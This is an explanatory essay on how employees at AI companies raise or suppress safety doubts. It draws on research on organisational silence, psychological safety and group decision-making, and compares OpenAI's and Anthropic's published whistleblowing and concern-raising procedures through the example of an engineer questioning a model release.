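# Internal dissent at AI companies: how warnings are raised, how they are suppressed, and what dissent procedures cost

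## What internal dissent is, and why people stay silent

Internal dissent is stated disagreement with a decision or practice by someone inside the organisation, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. In a simple case, an engineer at an AI company has worked on the safety tests for a new model, which the company plans to release in a week. The team tested an earlier version for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and nobody has repeated those tests since the last round of training. The engineer doubts that the earlier tests are enough, but the manager is satisfied and the colleagues seem content. The engineer can speak up at the next meeting, write to someone senior, go to a regulator, resign, or say nothing.

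People who study such cases disagree about where the engineer should take the doubt. Some would rely on ordinary argument within the team, others on a formal channel inside the company, others on legal protection for employees who go to outside authorities, and others on collective statements and public resignations. All four approaches depend on the engineer speaking up, which people in that position often don't do.

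### Disagreement about risk and reports of misconduct

The engineer is questioning a judgement about how much testing is enough, not accusing anyone. If company policy required the team to repeat the tests after the last round of training, and someone had falsely marked them as done, the engineer could make a misconduct report, an allegation that someone has broken a law or a company policy. An investigator can settle a misconduct report by finding out what happened and comparing it with the rule. This would not settle the original doubt, because everyone may agree on which tests the team ran and still disagree about what the results imply for a model that the public has not yet used.

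Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger, made to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. An engineer who takes test results to the board may be reporting a breach or only a danger. Retaliation is any adverse treatment of a person because they raised a concern, including dismissal and less visible acts such as leaving them out of meetings.

Most disagreements about AI safety are probably disagreements about risk, though this claim rests on argument rather than a count. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out safeguards for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She expects the most consequential dissents there to be technical disputes about unsafe model development. Her description of the field supports this. Experts differ widely in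 their estimates of the risk, the science of testing models is young, and companies often define their danger thresholds loosely. When a threshold is vague, an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can seldom show that the threshold has been crossed.

### Who decides, and what a safety framework is

The three decisions that matter most are whether to train a model, whether to use it inside the company, and whether to release it. Outsiders can easily overlook internal use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected the most advanced systems to be used there first, including for research on the next generation of AI, and judged that governance of this stage appeared absent at the time. An engineer may therefore be worried about a model the public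 has never heard of.

Senior managers usually make these decisions, under a board of directors. Some companies have added other bodies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the technical teams who work directly with a model will be the first to know of an emerging risk. Similarly, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) write in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who apply a company's own rules know whether the company is following them, while senior management and the board may not.

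Those rules make up the safety framework, a company's published statement of which risks it tests for and which safeguards it requires. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with one as of May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A framework typically lists model capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, a report to an internal body, or a halt. Homewood and colleagues distinguish whether a company complies with its framework from whether the framework is adequate to the risk. An engineer who says the team skipped a required test is reporting misconduct, while one who says the required tests are too weak is dissenting about adequacy, an objection that even a fully compliant company can face.

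### Why doubts go unspoken

The usual vocabulary for the engineer's options comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change things (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more of a chance. Hirschman generally treated exit as no burden unless loyalty is present, and voice as a burden because it takes time and effort. On this reasoning, an engineer who can easily find another job will tend to leave quietly, and the company loses both the employee and the warning. The protests that followed the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 later persuaded Hirschman that his argument applied to normal times, and that people do not always experience speaking out as a burden.

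Hirschman's scheme concerns a single member's choice. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) try to explain why whole workforces stay quiet. They define "organisational silence" as employees widely withholding information about potential problems, and they trace it largely to management. Top managers dislike negative feedback, especially from subordinates. Many also believe, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Managers with these beliefs seldom ask for criticism and react badly when they get it. Employees discuss their experiences with each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

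That conclusion can be wrong. *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter account of the same work, gives the example of an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, whether or not they are related, and the story spreads. Leaders can also mistake silence for consensus. On the day of release, the engineer's manager could truthfully say that nobody had objected.

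For direct evidence of what holds people back, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with those above them. The interviewees could give several reasons:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
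|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |

The sample is small, all the interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university who had volunteered, and the study doesn't show whether their concerns were justified. The percentages are too close together to support a firm ranking. Even so, fear of losing a job or a promotion was only one of several worries, and a policy that forbids dismissal for speaking up would leave most of the others in place. About a third of the interviewees also mentioned their inexperience or low rank, which matters in the engineer's case because the people closest to the tests may be quite junior.

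Milliken and colleagues describe a sequence, partly speculative, in which a person labeled a complainer loses credibility, then drops out of informal discussions, and then finds it hard to get help from colleagues. The person's work suffers, which seems to confirm the label. An engineer who objects to one release may therefore have less influence over the next.

Fear of such consequences varies from team to team, even within one company. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. She distinguishes it from closeness, since members of a close-knit team may be less willing to disagree. In her earlier work in hospitals, nurses in some teams reported medication errors openly, while a nurse in another team at the same hospital said of people who made mistakes,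 "You get put on trial!"

For the 1999 study, Edmondson received survey answers from 427 members of 51 teams at an American office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. She separately asked managers who received each team's work to rate the team. Teams that felt safer reported more learning behaviour, meaning that they sought feedback, talked about errors and asked for help. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.60 when the outside managers rated the learning behaviour, which is still high and harder to explain by some teams answering every question positively. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it cannot show whether the feeling of safety or the learning behaviour came first. The study supports the general claim that people share awkward information where they expect no punishment for it, but it does not measure dissent, since admitting an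 error to colleagues is a milder act than telling an executive to delay a product.

Another obstacle is pluralistic ignorance, an idea the social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced about a century ago. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes it as a situation in which group members systematically misjudge their peers' attitudes and feelings. In the engineer's meeting, six people might each have doubts, see five calm faces and conclude that they are alone. Senior people can make the same mistake. *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) argues that when a firm is doing badly, outside directors tend to underestimate how far their fellow directors share their concerns about its strategy. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public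 corporations and found that directors were likely to keep their doubts to themselves when the rest of the board expressed none.

In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, however, 26 of the 34 people who had stayed silent said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. An anonymous poll might be enough to end silence caused by pluralistic ignorance, since it would show people that others agree with them. If people already know that others share their concern, a poll adds little, and any remedy has to change what happens to the person who speaks up or what the organisation does with the warning.

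### The speaker's calculation

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to a "subjective expected utility calculus", in which people weigh each outcome by how likely they think it is. A simple version says that speaking pays when

p × V > C

where p is the amount by which speaking raises the chance that the decision changes, V is the value of that change to the speaker, and C is the expected personal cost of speaking.

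Invented numbers can illustrate the engineer's case, measured in months of the engineer's pay. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that two more weeks of testing would find it. The engineer would give up 100 months' pay to prevent the harm, so the extra testing is worth 0.10 × 100 = 10 months. The engineer puts the cost of the delay at 2 months, so V, the net value of the delay, is 10 − 2 = 8 months. With a week to go, an objection raises the chance of a delay by only 5 percentage points, so p × V is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 months.

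But the engineer also sees a 5% chance of losing the job, which would be as bad as losing 12 months' pay, and a 40% chance of becoming known as a complainer, which would be as bad as losing one month's pay. The expected cost, C, is (0.05 × 12) + (0.40 × 1) = 1.0 month's pay. That is more than twice the expected benefit, so the engineer stays silent despite believing that the release should wait.

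This reasoning is neither cowardly nor foolish, but the result can still be bad for everyone else. The possible victims of a cyberattack affect the decision only as far as the engineer cares about them. If the warning is sound, the benefit of a delay is spread across the company and the public, while the engineer alone bears C. Several engineers with the same doubt may each wait for another to speak first. Pluralistic ignorance makes silence more likely, because an engineer who expects no support will underestimate p and probably overestimate C.

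Courage, in these terms, is the willingness to speak when C is larger than p × V. Here the gap is 0.6 months' pay, though its size depends partly on perception. Milliken and colleagues note that the calculation leaves out emotion, and that frightened people more readily recall information that fits their fear, which can lead them to overestimate the danger. In Hirschman's later view, someone who values having spoken, whatever comes of it, gets a benefit that p × V omits, which would narrow the gap.

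A procedure can reduce the courage needed by raising p × V or lowering C. Suppose the company must have independent experts examine the objection before the release, and this raises p from 5% to 20%. Then p × V rises to 1.6, which is more than the original C, so speaking up is worthwhile. Alternatively, suppose the engineer can object anonymously through a representative, which cuts the chance of dismissal to 1% and the chance of a bad reputation to 10%. C then falls to 0.22, and speaking up is worthwhile even though p is still 5%.

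Edmondson similarly proposes that people will admit errors if they believe that the team will not reject them and that it can use the information. In her data, psychological safety was associated with learning behaviour, but confidence in the team's abilities had no separate association once she controlled for safety. This result may not be a reason to work on C before p, because her measure asked whether the team could achieve its goals rather than whether a manager would listen. A quarter of the people whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed also gave futility as a reason for silence.

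When speaking up is easier, people also raise weaker doubts. Without the representative, and with p at 5%, speaking is worthwhile only for an engineer who puts the chance of a serious flaw above 22%. With the representative, the threshold drops to about 6%. Some of the extra warnings will be right, but many will be false alarms that somebody has to examine.

### Reporting and resolution

A dissent channel is a set procedure for raising a disagreement with people who can act on it, outside the normal line of management. Hastings-Woodhouse looked at the channels of several US government agencies and divides them by what they require of leaders. A reporting mechanism makes leaders aware of a dissent but hardly obliges them to respond. A resolution mechanism obliges the organisation to examine the dissent and reach a reasoned decision. Resolution doesn't require consensus, although Hastings-Woodhouse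 describes consensus as its aim. If a panel studies an engineer's objection and rejects it for stated reasons, it has resolved the dissent even if the engineer remains unconvinced.

A reporting mechanism can lower C, particularly if it hides the speaker's name, but it may barely change p. Lowering C also takes more than a written policy. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using dissent channels, even though most of the agencies formally prohibit retaliation. She recommends a surrogate who represents the dissenter anonymously. This may not hide the dissenter's identity in a small team, since only a few people will know that nobody repeated the tests.

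A resolution mechanism mainly raises p, the chance that an objection succeeds. Hastings-Woodhouse's preferred model is the procedure of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews the case. Ideally, the panel's members have expertise in the issue and come from outside the dissenter's chain of command, and the dissenter can appeal. Anonymity alone makes every objection less risky to raise, sound or unsound. A competent panel has the advantage that it mostly helps objections backed by good evidence, so it should encourage well-founded warnings more than idle ones. But a review takes time, and the engineer has a week. Unless the rules delay the release until the panel decides, customers may already be using the model by then.

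## The case for open argument followed by one decision-maker

The engineer can most simply raise the doubt at the next meeting. People who favour this approach see most disagreements about AI safety as technical and best settled by those who know the model. They think colleagues should argue the matter out, one accountable person should decide, and everyone, including those who argued against the decision, should then help carry it out.

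The main reason is that the engineer's colleagues already have most of the technical context. To judge whether the old cyberattack tests are still valid, someone has to know what the last round of training changed, whether similar changes have shifted test results before, and how long repeating them would take. A lawyer, a regulator or a panel from another department would have to learn this from the colleagues with a week to go before the release. OpenAI, too, prefers employees to start with normal business channels.

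### Disagree and commit

In *High Output Management* (1983), Andy Grove, who led the chip maker Intel, gave an early and detailed account of how this should work. He starts with businesses that depend on fast-changing knowledge, where new graduates know the current technology but have no authority. As they are promoted, they gain authority, but their technical knowledge ages. At Intel, he writes, "we managers get a little more obsolete every day." If managers decided everything by rank, people who no longer understood the technology would be making the decisions.

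In Grove's remedy, people first discuss the issue freely, then reach a clear decision, and then fully support it, even if they disagree with it. He thinks that honest people with the same facts will often still disagree, and that a company can tolerate this as long as they all back the decision.

Grove attaches several conditions. The decision should rest with people at the lowest competent level who are close to the problem and have also learned judgement from their own mistakes. During the discussion everyone should speak as an equal. A senior person may decide by rank only after a full discussion has failed to produce a consensus, and Grove calls it destructive to do so earlier. Managers should also settle six questions in advance: what the decision is, when it is due, who will make it, whom they must consult, who can veto it, and who must be told afterwards.

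Grove's example is expanding an Intel plant in the Philippines. Two construction managers and two manufacturing managers had to choose between a multistorey building beside the existing plant and a cheaper, lower building some distance away. They chose the multistorey building, and Grove, who held the veto, questioned their reasoning before he approved it. He warns that a surprise veto, however sound, will look like political manoeuvring. In the AI case, the engineer would know whom to convince, and by what date, if the six questions were settled early.

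This practice is now called "disagree and commit". Intel's *Our values* includes the phrase, although some people credit it to Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems. Amazon's leadership principles include "Have Backbone; Disagree and Commit". In his shareholder letter for 2016, published as *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos explained how he used the phrase and recommended it for cases where someone has a firm view, the group has no consensus and nobody can know the answer for sure.

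Bezos says that bosses should "disagree and commit" too, though people usually cite the rule to explain why subordinates should fall in line. He had doubts about a proposed Amazon Studios series, told the team why, and then backed it because they still wanted to go ahead. Convincing him first would have taken much longer. He stresses that he really disagreed and that the team had a chance to weigh his view before he gave way. In the engineer's case, a manager who followed this example might agree to two more weeks of testing despite not sharing the engineer's doubts.

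People who commit to a decision should still report new evidence. Bezos advises making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like, but adds that a company must then be good at noticing and correcting its mistakes. It can't do that if the people who lost the argument feel obliged to stop reporting problems. If the engineer loses the argument, helps with the release and then sees a worrying test result, reporting it doesn't break that commitment.

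### Reversible and irreversible decisions

In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2015, Bezos had already limited the fast procedure to reversible decisions. Type 1 decisions, which he calls "one-way doors", are consequential and irreversible or nearly so, and he wants the company to make them slowly and after wide consultation. Type 2 decisions, or "two-way doors", can be reversed, so a small group or one person with good judgement should make them quickly.

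He was mainly worried about large companies that use the slow process for everything and so stop experimenting. In a footnote he writes that companies that make the opposite mistake, habitually using the light process for Type 1 decisions, "go extinct before they get large". He admits that this leaves some survivorship bias in his argument, since those companies are no longer around to study.

The distinction is harder to apply to AI than to a television series. A company can stop a training run and delete the result. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), other people will have copies. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo harm that an attacker has already done with it. A later letter from Amazon describes a two-way door as a decision one can reverse with few or no ramifications. By that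 test, the release is a one-way door if the engineer is right about the flaw, and close to a two-way door if the manager is right that there isn't one. They may therefore disagree about which procedure to use for the same reason they disagree about the release. If the manager alone classifies the decision, the manager also decides how much argument it gets.

Grove's advice has a similar limit. To give hesitant employees confidence, he wants them to understand that "nobody has ever died from making a wrong business decision", or from being overruled. That still holds for an engineer who is overruled at an AI company, but it may not hold for a wrong decision about a model that could help with cyberattacks.

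### What managers fear from other routes

Part of the case for open argument is that the alternatives can go wrong. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article by a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, says executives "rightly fear" that their companies might become unmanageable and that staff might feel free to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

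A serious argument about a model's safety often depends on details that a competitor would like to have, such as how the company trained the model and what an unreleased version can do. Some details could also help an attacker. Secrecy is therefore a reasonable ground for keeping the argument inside the company, where a team can discuss all of this in a meeting without telling anyone new. But it is a weak objection to an internal panel whose members already have access to the same information.

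Managers also worry that a disagreement will never end. Bezos describes disputes between teams whose goals differ so much that more meetings won't help. He recommends taking these quickly to someone more senior, because otherwise the side with more stamina wins, and he calls "You've worn me down" an awful way to make decisions. When Amazon decided to let other sellers compete with it on its own product pages, many employees disagreed with the whole direction. Hundreds of smaller decisions followed, and many of them went up to the senior team. By Bezos's argument, a dissent channel with several rounds of appeal could reward persistence more than evidence.

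People can also use objections to gain an advantage. If two teams want the same computers for their training runs, one could raise a safety concern about the other's run, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the concern was sincere. People's interests can also shape their objections without any cynicism. In the Philippines case, Grove expected the construction managers to favour the site that was easier to build on and the manufacturing managers to favour the one that was easier to run. He gave both sides equal representation and let them argue face to face. Colleagues who know the work are probably better than outsiders at spotting a weak objection, but they may also have interests of their own, and a self-interested objection can still be correct.

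### Whether groups use what one member knows

All of this assumes that a group will make good use of what its members know. Psychologists have tested this with a task called a hidden profile, in which they divide the facts among the members so that each person's share points to the wrong choice, while all the facts together point to the right one. The engineer may be in a similar position. Everyone in the meeting knows the early tests went well, but perhaps only the engineer knows why the later training could have changed the results.

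Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 university students to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. The students first read about the candidates alone and then met in groups of four. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive attributes and four negative ones, while B and C each had four of both. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all four of A's negative attributes but only two of the positive ones, and all four of B's positive attributes but only one of the negative ones. The four members of such a group together had all the facts about A and B, so they could have worked out that A was better.

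Groups chose candidate A 83% of the time when every member had all the information, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the information was divided among members, groups tended to choose the candidate most members had preferred at the start. The students' recall of the candidates before and after the discussion suggested that talking had preserved their distorted impressions.

Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. A simple calculation illustrates the second point. If each person who knows a fact has probability q of mentioning it, independently of the others, then the chance that a fact known to n people comes up is

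1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. The group can therefore miss a fact even when nobody suppresses it.

Later research supports this. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A long meeting about test results everyone already knew would therefore do little to improve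 the decision of the engineer's team.

Disagreement at the start of a meeting seems to help groups decide well. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members began with different preferences found the best candidate significantly more often, even when nobody had initially preferred that candidate, and did better still when someone had. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to more intense discussion, and partly to discussion that was less biased towards facts every member already had and towards members' existing preferences.

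The engineer's objection could therefore help the team even if it was wrong about the tests, by making others look harder at the release. The result also gives some support to Grove's rule that senior people shouldn't use their rank early. If the manager announces a preference first, others may adopt it before they have said what they know. A team could guard against this by having everyone write down a recommendation before the meeting.

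Familiarity among team members may also help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each member had different clues, groups in which at least two people knew each other did better, apparently because they pooled their information. This favours arguing within the team, although Edmondson noted that closeness can also discourage disagreement.

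A manager can assign a devil's advocate to argue against a release. The assigned critic takes no personal risk, because everyone knows the manager assigned the role, but sincere dissent may be more useful. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who role-played dissent with people who sincerely held a minority view, and found that the sincere dissenters did more to stimulate good ideas in the group. One plausible reason is that colleagues can treat an assigned objection as an exercise, but when an objection is sincere they have to ask why someone they respect believes it. An assigned critic may also never mention a crucial problem, such as a gap in the tests, if only the engineer knows about it.

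These experiments support open argument, provided the person with the doubt speaks up and the others believe the doubt is real. They don't test the rest of Grove's model, because the groups in the hidden-profile studies chose together and had no boss to overrule them. More importantly, a student who preferred an unpopular candidate risked little by saying so.

### When the decision-maker controls the dissenter's career

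The person who hears an objection often also decides the dissenter's pay, promotion and next project. An engineer who argues against a release may be criticising a plan the manager has already promised to executives. Even a manager who never punishes dissent can't easily prove that to a new employee. So the approach may work well for senior people with secure reputations and badly for the junior staff who ran the tests.

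Defenders of this approach reply that a manager who punishes dissent is failing at the job. Grove quotes a car company executive who was told when fired that people who did well there waited to hear their superiors' views and then supported them. Grove calls this a terrible way to manage because decisions are then based on less information than the company has. He also defended Intel's shared office space and lack of reserved parking as ways to keep rank from blocking ideas. Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor, says Amazon expects employees at every level to speak up if they think the company is doing something wrong.

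In Grove's experience, junior people hold back more from fear of losing face when a senior person overrules them than from fear of sanctions or dismissal. The interviews by Milliken and colleagues loosely fit this, since fear of a negative label came up somewhat more often than fear of punishment. A manager can do a lot to reduce embarrassment by thanking people for objections and by being seen to lose arguments. A formal channel may do less, because colleagues can also think badly of someone who uses it.

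Most of the evidence that such cultures work comes from people close to the companies. In Workforce's *Is It Still Intel Inside*, the Stanford professor Robert Burgelman says that Intel preserved free debate regardless of rank, but he taught courses to its senior managers. Quartz's *Silicon Valley’s confrontational management style started with Andy Grove* describes debates with raised voices and no concern for feelings, and notes that Fortune named Grove one of the world's toughest bosses in 1984. Some people enjoy arguing this way, but others would rather keep their doubts to themselves. Grove admits that many middle managers at Intel had trouble expressing their views forcefully.

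A better argument for starting with the manager is that most people do so anyway. According to Transformer, whistleblowers usually raise their concerns informally, generally more than once, long before they approach a journalist. A company that listened at that stage would avoid many later disputes. But the people in the article had already raised their concerns informally, and almost all of them had then tried an official channel, both without success.

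The defenders' reply depends on managers wanting to hear bad news, and whether they do depends on who is harmed by a mistake. If Intel had put its plant in the wrong place, Intel would have borne the cost, so Grove had good reason to listen. If an AI company releases a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, while a delay hurts the manager immediately. A manager in that position can run an open meeting, listen politely and still give the objection too little weight. Grove's model allows someone else to hold the veto, but the engineer would need a way to reach that person without the manager's help.

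## The case for formal internal channels, and how AI companies have built them

Supporters of formal internal channels want engineers to be able to raise concerns without going through their managers. The company decides in advance who receives a concern, what that person must do with it, and how to protect whoever raised it. Supporters expect this to bring out warnings that managers would otherwise filter out, before anyone feels driven to call a journalist.

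Managers can filter warnings without any bad faith. Executives have no time to hear every worry, so somebody has to choose. Suppose a concern has to pass through n managers, each of whom passes it on with probability r. It then reaches the top with probability

rⁿ

If a concern must go through three managers in turn, and each passes on 70% of what they hear, about 34% of concerns reach the top, compared with 70% if they go through a single, equally selective reviewer. This calculation treats all concerns alike, but managers have the most reason to soften or drop a warning that threatens a launch date, so fewer of those warnings would probably get through.

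A channel also leaves a dated record. An executive who ignores a remark in a meeting can later claim that nobody objected, but that is harder when another department has logged a written concern. The record should make an objection more likely to change the decision, even if nobody has to agree with it.

Companies have their own reason to favor internal channels, since the reviewers already work there and can see confidential material. When it announced its current policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that staff may make legally protected disclosures but may not otherwise reveal trade secrets, citing the technology's implications for US national security. An employee who can take a concern to a reviewer inside the company doesn't have to work out which outside disclosures are legally protected.

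Many people who report to an authority seem to try their own organisation first. *AI Companies* is an open call for companies to publish their policies, issued by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who raise concerns. It cites a 2021 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Three-quarters of the people who had received SEC awards for their information had first raised the problem internally. They had given successful tips about breaches of financial law, so the share may be different among engineers with doubts about a test.

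Reporting internally first can also be dangerous. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented involved people who did so. A high share is expected if most people report internally first. But if the 75% and 95% figures described the same group, those people would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others ((95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3). The figures come from different groups, so this is only a rough indication. A higher rate is plausible, though, because an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know has spoken. An internal channel may therefore expose the people it is supposed to protect, and the risk depends a good deal on the channel's design.

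### One concern at OpenAI

In October 2024, after criticism of the agreements it had asked departing staff to sign, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns. On 12 January 2026, it replaced that three-page document with a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), which applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

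OpenAI wants employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, but an engineer can take a concern to the Compliance team at any time, either by name or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI opened in April 2024.

What happens next depends on whether the doubt counts as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include intentional violations of its policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI, while its examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The engineer can report misconduct if someone knowingly marked the cyberattack tests as done, but if the team forgot to repeat them, the same gap looks more like a safety concern, even if the framework required the tests. The engineer may not know which happened. OpenAI tells people who are unsure whether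 something is misconduct to report it anyway.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams, and it may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with departments such as HR and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome" and on any discipline. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the person who made the report hears back within 30 days of making it. In some cases, including those involving retaliation, OpenAI may contact that person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

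OpenAI reviews safety concerns, but expressly says that these reviews are not formal investigations. Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people are already involved. Or they may pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the engineer who raised the concern when the review is over, but nobody has to tell them whether the objection was correct.

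If the executives approving the release believe that the cyberattack tests are up to date, they lack sufficient information, and Compliance can correct that without any expertise in hacking. But if they know the tests are old and have decided that the last round of training probably changed little, then the right people have made the decision knowing the facts. Compliance could reasonably close the matter, even though the engineer might still be right about the model.

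OpenAI has a fair argument for limiting the review in this way, since Compliance officers lack the technical team's context and the limit leaves one accountable person in charge, as Grove's model requires. But deciding whether information is "sufficient" also takes technical judgement. The engineer and the manager disagree about whether old test results are enough information for a release, so the outcome depends heavily on which experts Compliance consults. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment, found it unclear whether those experts come from inside or outside the company. OpenAI also doesn't commit to choosing people from outside the engineer's own team.

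The safety track falls between what Hastings-Woodhouse calls a reporting mechanism and a resolution mechanism. Compliance has to look into the concern, but nobody has to give the engineer a reasoned decision on its substance. OpenAI acknowledges that people can disagree in good faith about safety and that some will remain dissatisfied.

Timing is also a problem. OpenAI sets targets of two business days and 30 days for misconduct reports but none for safety concerns. Neither procedure requires OpenAI to delay a release. If the engineer reports misconduct a week before the release, the promised update could arrive 23 days after the release.

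### The same concern at Anthropic

Anthropic's published channel focuses more narrowly on possible breaches of the company's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic first published the procedure in December 2025. AIWI regards it as the second major AI company to publish such a policy and the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. Anthropic (2026) released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and aligned the procedure with version 3.0 of the RSP.

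It also let employees ask informally about possible breaches. The engineer could ask whether the RSP allows a release based on the earlier tests, without the question counting as a report. This helps employees who don't know the rules well or who fear being seen as accusers. Many such questions probably have an innocent answer, and an informal reply can make an investigation unnecessary. But a colleague may reassure an employee about a matter that deserved a proper report.

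If the engineer wants to make a report, they can send it by email or use an anonymous hotline run by an outside company, NAVEX. By default the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who puts the framework into practice. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The engineer can choose another recipient, and under the version published that month, a report about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president. The board receives quarterly updates.

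The Responsible Scaling Officer is well placed to judge a report, since few people know better what the RSP requires. But the officer also has a conflict of interest, because a finding that Anthropic released a model in breach of the RSP would mean that the officer's own system had failed. The alternative recipients and the updates to the board reduce this conflict, but the president is also an executive, and a quarterly update may come long after a release.

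To succeed, the engineer's report has to identify something in the RSP that Anthropic failed to do. Version 3.0 rests largely on published safety goals and on Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risk from all its deployed models. The engineer might argue that a Risk Report relied on outdated tests without making this clear, which is a compliance question that someone can check against the document. If the Risk Report described the tests accurately and still concluded that the risk was acceptable, the engineer disagrees with Anthropic's judgement, and the noncompliance procedure offers little help.

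### When the framework itself seems wrong

Anthropic publishes no formal procedure for an employee who thinks the company has followed every rule in the RSP but that the rules are too weak. Its listed channels do include a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. A suggestion there may reach the right people and may be more persuasive than a formal complaint, but the employee again has to argue openly, with the same problems of rank and reputation.

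AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under unpublished policies. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed companies in late 2025, Anthropic said that its whistleblowing policy covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific policy, as well as pressure to suppress safety concerns. Since the policy it published that December covers only breaches of the RSP, the wider protection is presumably in an unpublished document. Employees can look it up, but a job applicant or a regulator can't easily check what it obliges Anthropic to do.

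Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, shows why the distinction matters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Anthropic for retreating in that version from its earlier commitments to pause. An employee who thought in January that Anthropic was about to break such a commitment could have called it noncompliance, but by March the same worry may have amounted only to disagreement with the new rules. Anthropic wrote in a later clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but an employee could not report a decision not to pause as a breach of that permission.

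A channel that only accepts reports of noncompliance covers fewer concerns when the company relaxes its safety framework, even if the channel's own rules stay the same. Stricter or more precise commitments could let employees report more. For example, the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, which would also make more safety disputes reportable.

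Anthropic keeps revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Under version 3.2, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Outside reviewers may find a weakness that worried an employee, and the Trust's involvement should make them harder for executives to influence. But the Trust holds the power to request a review, so an employee would first have to get its attention.

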